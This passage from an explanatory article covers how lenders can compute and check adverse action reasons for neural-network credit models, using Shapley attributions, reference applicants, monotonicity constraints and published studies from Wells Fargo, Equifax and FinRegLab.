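Here *r* is the profile the lender compares the applicant with. The loss on utilisation does not depend on the rest of the record, so the log-odds would fall by exactly that amount if the applicant's utilisation matched that in *r*.

Additivity also limits what a scorecard can learn. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that 85 per cent utilisation has the same WoE in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments.

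### Where this breaks down for a network

A neural network can treat those two files differently, but there is then no separate loss to read off for each feature. In the four-factor example, correcting each factor on its own lowers the log-odds by amounts that add up to 13.5, more than the whole gap of 9.5, because the joint penalty is counted twice. Adding each factor on its own to the reference raises the log-odds by amounts that add up to only 5.5, because the joint penalty is left out.

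A network's response to a feature can also change direction. Suppose the log-odds are lowest at a utilisation of 30 per cent, 0.5 higher at zero and 2 higher at 90 per cent. A lender that assumed zero was best would calculate the loss at 90 per cent as 1.5 instead of 2. Worse, it might tell someone who hardly uses their cards that their utilisation was too high. According to FinRegLab, models often learn that very low credit use goes with higher risk, so lenders have to expect this.

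### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a method for models of this kind. They worked in the model-risk department of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has five steps:

1. Convert the predicted probability of default into log-odds, *f*.
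2. Choose a reference applicant *xᴬ* whom the model would approve.
3. Group strongly correlated features into factors.
4. Divide the gap *f(xᴰ)* − *f(xᴬ)* between the declined applicant *xᴰ* and the reference among the factors.
5. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

For the fourth step, Nair and colleagues derive from first principles the same average over orders that defines the Shapley value. With a single reference applicant, this average is called baseline Shapley. A lender that uses five factors can compute it from 32 model outputs without sampling.

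#### Two declined applicants

Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. They took the distribution of each of ten features from credit bureau data, but simulated the correlations and the defaults. Their network had three hidden layers. They constrained it so that predicted risk could not fall as delinquencies, overdue amounts or inquiries increased, and could not rise as the credit history got older. The cutoff for approval was a 25 per cent risk of default. They set each feature of the reference applicant to its 75th percentile, which gave a risk of 1.6 per cent.

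The table shows how they divided the gap for two declined applicants after grouping the ten features into five factors.

| Factor | Applicant with 29% risk | Applicant with 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.93 (59%) | 1.79 (30%) |
| Inquiries | 1.17 (36%) | 0 |
| Overdue accounts and amounts | 0 | 4.48 (76%) |
| Balances | 0.13 (4%) | −0.33 (−6%) |
| Utilisation | 0.02 (1%) | −0.02 (0%) |
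| Total gap in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

For one applicant, the reasons are the age of the credit history and inquiries. For the other, they are overdue accounts and the age of the credit history.

Grouping mattered most for the riskier applicant. Before grouping, the four largest attributions were 1.85 for accounts 30 days late, 1.71 for the amount overdue, 1.57 for the age of the history and 0.98 for accounts 60 days late. A notice with four reasons would have named late payment three times. Treating the three late-payment features as one factor also raised the attribution for the age of the history from 1.57 to 1.79, although that factor was still a single feature. The separate attributions for the three late-payment features add up to 4.55, slightly more than the group's 4.48, so adding them up would have been harmless here, but the lender can only know that by calculating both.

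The example shows that the calculation is easy and the output is readable. It doesn't show whether the reasons are correct, because Nair and colleagues didn't test faithfulness or compare alternative references.

### Monotonicity constraints

The network is monotone in a feature if worsening that feature, with everything else fixed, never lowers the predicted risk. For such a feature, every step in the Shapley calculation is zero or positive when the applicant is no better than the reference, and zero or negative when the applicant is no worse. The same is true of the average of those steps, which is the attribution. So a lender using a single reference never tells an applicant that a feature counted against them if they did better on it than the reference.

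For a network with one hidden layer, the effect of a small change in feature *j* is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_h w_h\,u_{hj}\,a'_h$$

where *u*ₕⱼ is the weight from the feature to hidden unit *h*, *w*ₕ is the weight from that unit to the output, and *a′*ₕ is the slope of the unit's activation function. Most activation functions never slope downwards, so one can guarantee a rising response by keeping every product *w*ₕ*u*ₕⱼ at or above zero. This is stricter than necessary, since only the sum has to stay positive. The algorithm that Nair and colleagues used adds a penalty for violations during training, checks whether the network is monotone, and increases the penalty until it is.

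Constraints don't remove interactions. The four-factor model is monotone in every factor, yet it still has a joint penalty to divide.

#### The cost in accuracy

A constraint that matches the real relationship need not worsen a network's predictions on new data, because it stops the network from fitting noise. In the simulation by Nair and colleagues, the unconstrained network had a 78.7 per cent chance of ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter in the test data. The constrained network had a 79.7 per cent chance, although it did slightly worse on the training data. Part of the difference could be luck, since there was only one test sample of 5,000 customers, but there is no sign that the constraint made the test predictions worse.

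A monotonicity constraint can do more harm when the true relationship changes direction. FinRegLab gives the example of total credit, where both too little and too much can signal risk. A monotone model would miss one of the two groups. The lender can leave the feature unconstrained and word the reason according to the applicant's side of the curve, or add another feature that captures the opposite trend. Sudjianto and Burakov built a similar case into their simulated credit data. A short history raised risk for applicants with low utilisation but lowered it for those with utilisation above about 18 per cent, so no constraint on length of history alone would be right for both groups.

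Nair and colleagues also want predictions to vary continuously. They think nobody could justify a jump to an applicant, because two applicants on either side of it get very different predicted risks however similar they are. This criticism also applies to scorecards that divide features into categories, the models lenders have explained for decades. A lender can explain a jump accurately by naming the threshold, so the objection works better as a criticism of the decision's fairness than of its explanation.

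### Constrained networks, unconstrained networks and proxies

Some lenders tried to avoid the problem by fitting a simple model to the same data or to the network's outputs and explaining that model instead. In the Edinburgh conference paper *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared such a proxy and several unconstrained models with a monotone network called NeuroDecision. All six authors worked for Equifax, the credit bureau that owns NeuroDecision, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

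The proxy was a logistic regression with the same 30 features as a NeuroDecision network that predicted serious late payment. Among people the network scored at 400, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The top four reason codes differed in content or order between the two models for 95 per cent of people. For one person, the largest loss in the network came from debts in collection, while in the proxy it came from card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four reasons.

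This is good evidence against proxies, even allowing for the authors' interest, because the proxy was supposed to explain that network. The 95 per cent figure includes lists with the same four reasons in a different order, so it overstates how often an applicant would receive a wrong reason. FinRegLab also reports wide agreement that proxies are too inaccurate for adverse action notices.

In another comparison, McBurnett and colleagues trained NeuroDecision and an unconstrained network on data from 200,000 people with subprime car loans. The two networks used the same 56 features, but their reason codes differed in 99.79 per cent of cases. This figure is much less informative, because two different networks can have different reasons for their predictions, and both sets of reason codes could be accurate. The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as how often reason codes differ between two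 NeuroDecision networks trained with different seeds.

McBurnett and colleagues' individual examples are more persuasive. For one applicant, the unconstrained network predicted a better score the more money was overdue. An accurate explanation of that network would have to include this, which would mislead anyone trying to improve their credit. They conclude that how a lender builds the model matters more than how the lender explains it, and these examples support that conclusion.

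They also found a problem with using the maximum as the reference. In a boosted-tree model of European personal loans, some real people scored higher than the reference profile, because the best value of a feature was not always at the end of its range. The two models were almost equally accurate on these loans. The Gini coefficient, which is twice the ranking probability minus one, was 0.421 for the constrained network, which used 30 features, and 0.424 for the unconstrained trees, which used 80.

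Their requirement that explanations use no other consumers' data goes beyond US law, since both methods in the official commentary compare the applicant with the average of other applicants.

### The reference applicant

The less risky applicant in the Wells Fargo example had a predicted risk of 29 per cent and needed to get down to 25 per cent to be approved, a shortfall of 0.22 in log-odds. The gap that Nair and colleagues divided was 3.24, because their reference applicant had a risk of only 1.6 per cent. About 93 per cent of that gap lies between the reference and the approval threshold, where the applicant would already have been approved.

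The age of the credit history got the largest attribution, and applicants can't lengthen their history quickly. But three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01. If each added about a third of that, as the nearly linear response in their plots suggests, one fewer inquiry would have been enough for approval. Dividing the distance to a near-ideal profile among the features doesn't show this.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. They point out that the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and that one of the commentary's methods uses people who narrowly passed. They also argue that applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they missed. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their example doesn't use one.

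In the earlier scorecard example, delinquency and history had the largest shortfalls against people who had narrowly passed. The ranking changes if shortfalls are measured from the maximum scores instead. Suppose the maximums are 100 for utilisation, 75 for history, 60 for delinquency and 55 for inquiries. The largest loss is then 80 points on utilisation, followed by 50 on delinquency. But people who narrowly pass also lose 55 points on utilisation. Measuring from the maximum favours features with a wide range of points, so the reasons can include weaknesses that most approved applicants share.

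#### Which applicants near the pass mark

Even when declined applicants are compared only with people near the pass mark, the reasons depend on which people are chosen, because they pass for different reasons. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov tested this on simulated credit records with a boosted-tree model. They compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, either drawn at random or chosen because the model treated them most like the applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of declined applicants.

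By contrast, replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent. So the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors, at least in a simulation where the model was accurate.

Random references can also produce strange reasons. One applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the length of the history contributed 0.40 towards the refusal, because the simulated population included the unusual effect described earlier. The contribution was zero when the references were similar applicants. But if those similar applicants have all missed payments, an applicant's own missed payments will contribute little, however much they raised the risk.

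Comparing against randomly drawn applicants near the pass mark is still the safer default, because it matches the commentary's example and doesn't hide a fault that the applicant shares with similar people. A lender should choose the rule once and apply it to everyone, since choosing it case by case would let staff pick the reasons.

### Joint effects

Dividing a joint penalty equally between its two causes can leave both off a short list of reasons. In the four-factor example, a notice with two reasons would omit utilisation, although correcting it would help more than correcting either of the factors named. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

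Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if utilisation is high or the history is short, and the applicant has both faults. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place because the other still triggers it, so a lender using this ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

| Rule for the penalty of 4 | Fall if this factor alone is corrected | Rise if this factor alone is added to the reference | Shapley value |
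|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults needed | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Either fault suffices | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The values are the same for utilisation and history. The Shapley value is 2 under both rules, so the applicant can't tell from it whether fixing one fault would help. The other two columns show this and require only two extra outputs per factor. When factors interact only in pairs, the Shapley value is exactly the average of the values in those two columns.

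In both cases the pair accounts for a total of 4, more than delinquency. A lender could therefore rank the pair as a unit and, if it ranks high enough to be included, name both members. The problem arises only when there are more adverse factors than places on the notice. This applicant has four adverse factors, so a notice with four reasons would name them all.

### Reasons and evidence of default

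An attribution measures how the model used a factor, which can differ from how much the factor reveals about default. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure for the second quantity, conditional weight of evidence:

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j})$$

Here *x*₋ⱼ is the record without factor *j*. If people who match the rest of the applicant's record default 10 per cent of the time, and including the applicant's card data raises the figure to 20 per cent, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the card data contribute ln 2.25, or 0.81, of evidence.

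In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated declines, card balances and utilisation contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average but supplied only 0.19 of additional evidence, because payment history and inquiries already carried much of the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov state that conditional weight of evidence (WoE) is not an adverse action reason. If two inputs duplicate each other, each has a conditional WoE of zero, even if the model refused the applicant because of them. A lender can use the measure to question whether a feature belongs in the model, but the adverse action notice has to describe the model that made the decision.

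### Tests of explanation tools on credit data

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest independent test of explanation tools for lending. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford ran the project jointly, with funding from Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures. Seven technology companies applied their tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools.

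The data came from one of the three national US credit bureaus. The researchers selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and predicted serious card delinquency, charge-off or bankruptcy within 24 months. They trained on 312,715 records and tested on 337,737. The four main models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a boosted-tree model and a large neural network. The last two used all 652 features.

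They checked the tools' reasons in two ways:

- They looked for other applicants who were similar on the features a tool had identified, and checked whether the model would probably reject them too.
- They improved the identified features and measured how far the predicted risk fell, compared with improving random features or features closely correlated with the identified ones.

Some tools passed both tests, even on the large models, while others did no better than correlated or even random features. No tool was best at every task. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models, so choosing a tool carefully matters more with a large network than with a simple one.

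The accurate tools often differed on individual features in the complex models. One might identify 30-day mortgage delinquencies and another 90-day ones. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, which supports explaining factors instead of single inputs.

The study has limits that matter for notices. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers could only compare tools with one another and with the random and correlated controls. The bureau also required them to hide the names of some features, so they could not test how features would be translated into the wording an applicant reads. Finally, improving a feature tests whether correcting it would help, and a tool could fail that test on some applicants while dividing the gap correctly, as the table of joint effects shows.

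#### What the 2026 framework adds

FinRegLab's later framework describes bank practice and reports no new experiments. Banks tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks, and many replace the software's default reference, a random sample of the development data, with approved applicants.

FinRegLab's example of grouping has eight features. The four with the largest attributions all concern late card payments, so an ungrouped notice would list the same reason four times. After grouping, the attributions are 0.7 for late payments, 0.2 for utilisation, and 0.1 each for unsecured balances and bankruptcy. FinRegLab sums the individual features' attributions to get these figures, so they may differ from Shapley values computed for the groups themselves.

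The framework also includes a test for each reason. The lender replaces all the features behind the reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, rescores the record, and checks that the risk falls and the reason drops down the list. It repeats this with several good applicants and averages the results. The drop in rank is weak evidence, because a factor close to its reference value gets a small attribution almost automatically. A stronger check, which FinRegLab also suggests, is to correct the factors left off the list and see whether any of them lowers the risk more than the listed ones do. In the four-factor example, this would flag utilisation and history.

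### The case for interpretable models only

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also held that complex models often have little or no advantage in accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records.

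Defenders of complex models can answer that an exact Shapley value describes the network itself, while a proxy is a different model. The law also requires the principal reasons, which a lender can give without fully explaining the network. Blattner and colleagues found that their more complex models generally predicted better than the simple ones and did better on measures of disparity between groups. Those models had not gone through the repeated refinement lenders normally carry out, so the advantage might be smaller in practice.

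The reply rebuts the charge that every explanation is false, but it doesn't resolve the worry that explanations lose information, because two networks with opposite rules for a joint penalty can have identical Shapley values. The Wells Fargo and Equifax comparisons also favour Rudin's side, since constraining the models barely reduced their accuracy.

There is a middle course. Nair and colleagues describe models that consist of one curve per feature plus interactions between pairs:

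$$f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A neural network can learn each of these functions. An analyst can plot them all, and adding the features in one order and then in the reverse order gives exact attributions for a single reference. A lender could train such a network alongside an unrestricted one and compare them on later data. Unless the unrestricted network is clearly more accurate, the lender gains little by using it, and its reasons are harder to check.

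### A procedure for one applicant

1. Fix the factors before scoring anyone. Put fields that depend on one another, such as balance, limit and utilisation, in the same factor, and assign every input to exactly one factor.

2. Fix the reference. A reasonable choice is 50 people drawn at random from those within 0.3 log-odds of the pass mark, the band that Sudjianto and Burakov used. Store the rows and the date.

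3. Calculate the attributions in log-odds for the deployed network, switching whole factors. With 12 factors and 50 references, the exact calculation takes 4,096 × 50 = 204,800 outputs, which a small network can produce quickly. With 30 factors it would take more than 50 billion, so sample random orders instead. Follow each order with its reverse and draw a new reference for every pair. At 59 outputs per pair, 250 pairs take about 14,750.

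4. Keep the factors that raised the risk, and verify the list with the earlier test for a top-k set, using standard errors that include the variation between sampled reference rows.

5. Test the list on the network. Correct each factor alone, including those left out, and add each one alone to the reference. Then correct the whole list and compare the fall in risk with that for random lists of the same length.

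6. Put the reasons into plain words and check their direction. "You are using too much of your available credit" is accurate only if lowering this applicant's utilisation lowers the predicted risk.

7. Record the applicant's data, the versions of the network, factor list and software, the reference rows, the random seeds, the number of draws, the attributions with their standard errors, the test results and the final wording. Another analyst should be able to reproduce the notice from this record.

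### When the reasons do not settle

If the list of reasons changes between seeds, the lender should first draw more samples, up to a maximum set in advance. If two factors remain tied for last place on the list, the lender can name both, because Regulation B's limit of four reasons is advisory. The limit on key factors for a credit score is strict, so the score provider needs a written tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the factor whose correction lowers the risk more. Rerunning the software until one factor ranks higher would leave the choice to chance.

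If the list is steady but the tests in step 5 identify a factor that isn't on it, the cause is probably an interaction. The lender can look for the interacting factor by correcting the missing factor together with others, one pair at a time, and name both if their joint effect is larger than that of a listed reason. If the leading reason depends on which near-pass applicants the lender drew, more reference rows will help. If it depends on the rule for choosing them, the lender should keep to its fixed rule and add the other leading reason to the notice, since adding rows won't resolve the difference.

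Disagreement between retrained networks is a reason to review the model, but it doesn't affect this applicant's notice.

When many applicants have unsettled reasons, the lender should change the model, for instance by limiting interactions between inputs, adding monotonicity constraints or removing near-duplicate inputs. It could also return to a scorecard, but it would have to use the scorecard to make the decisions too, because a scorecard's reasons don't explain a network's refusal.
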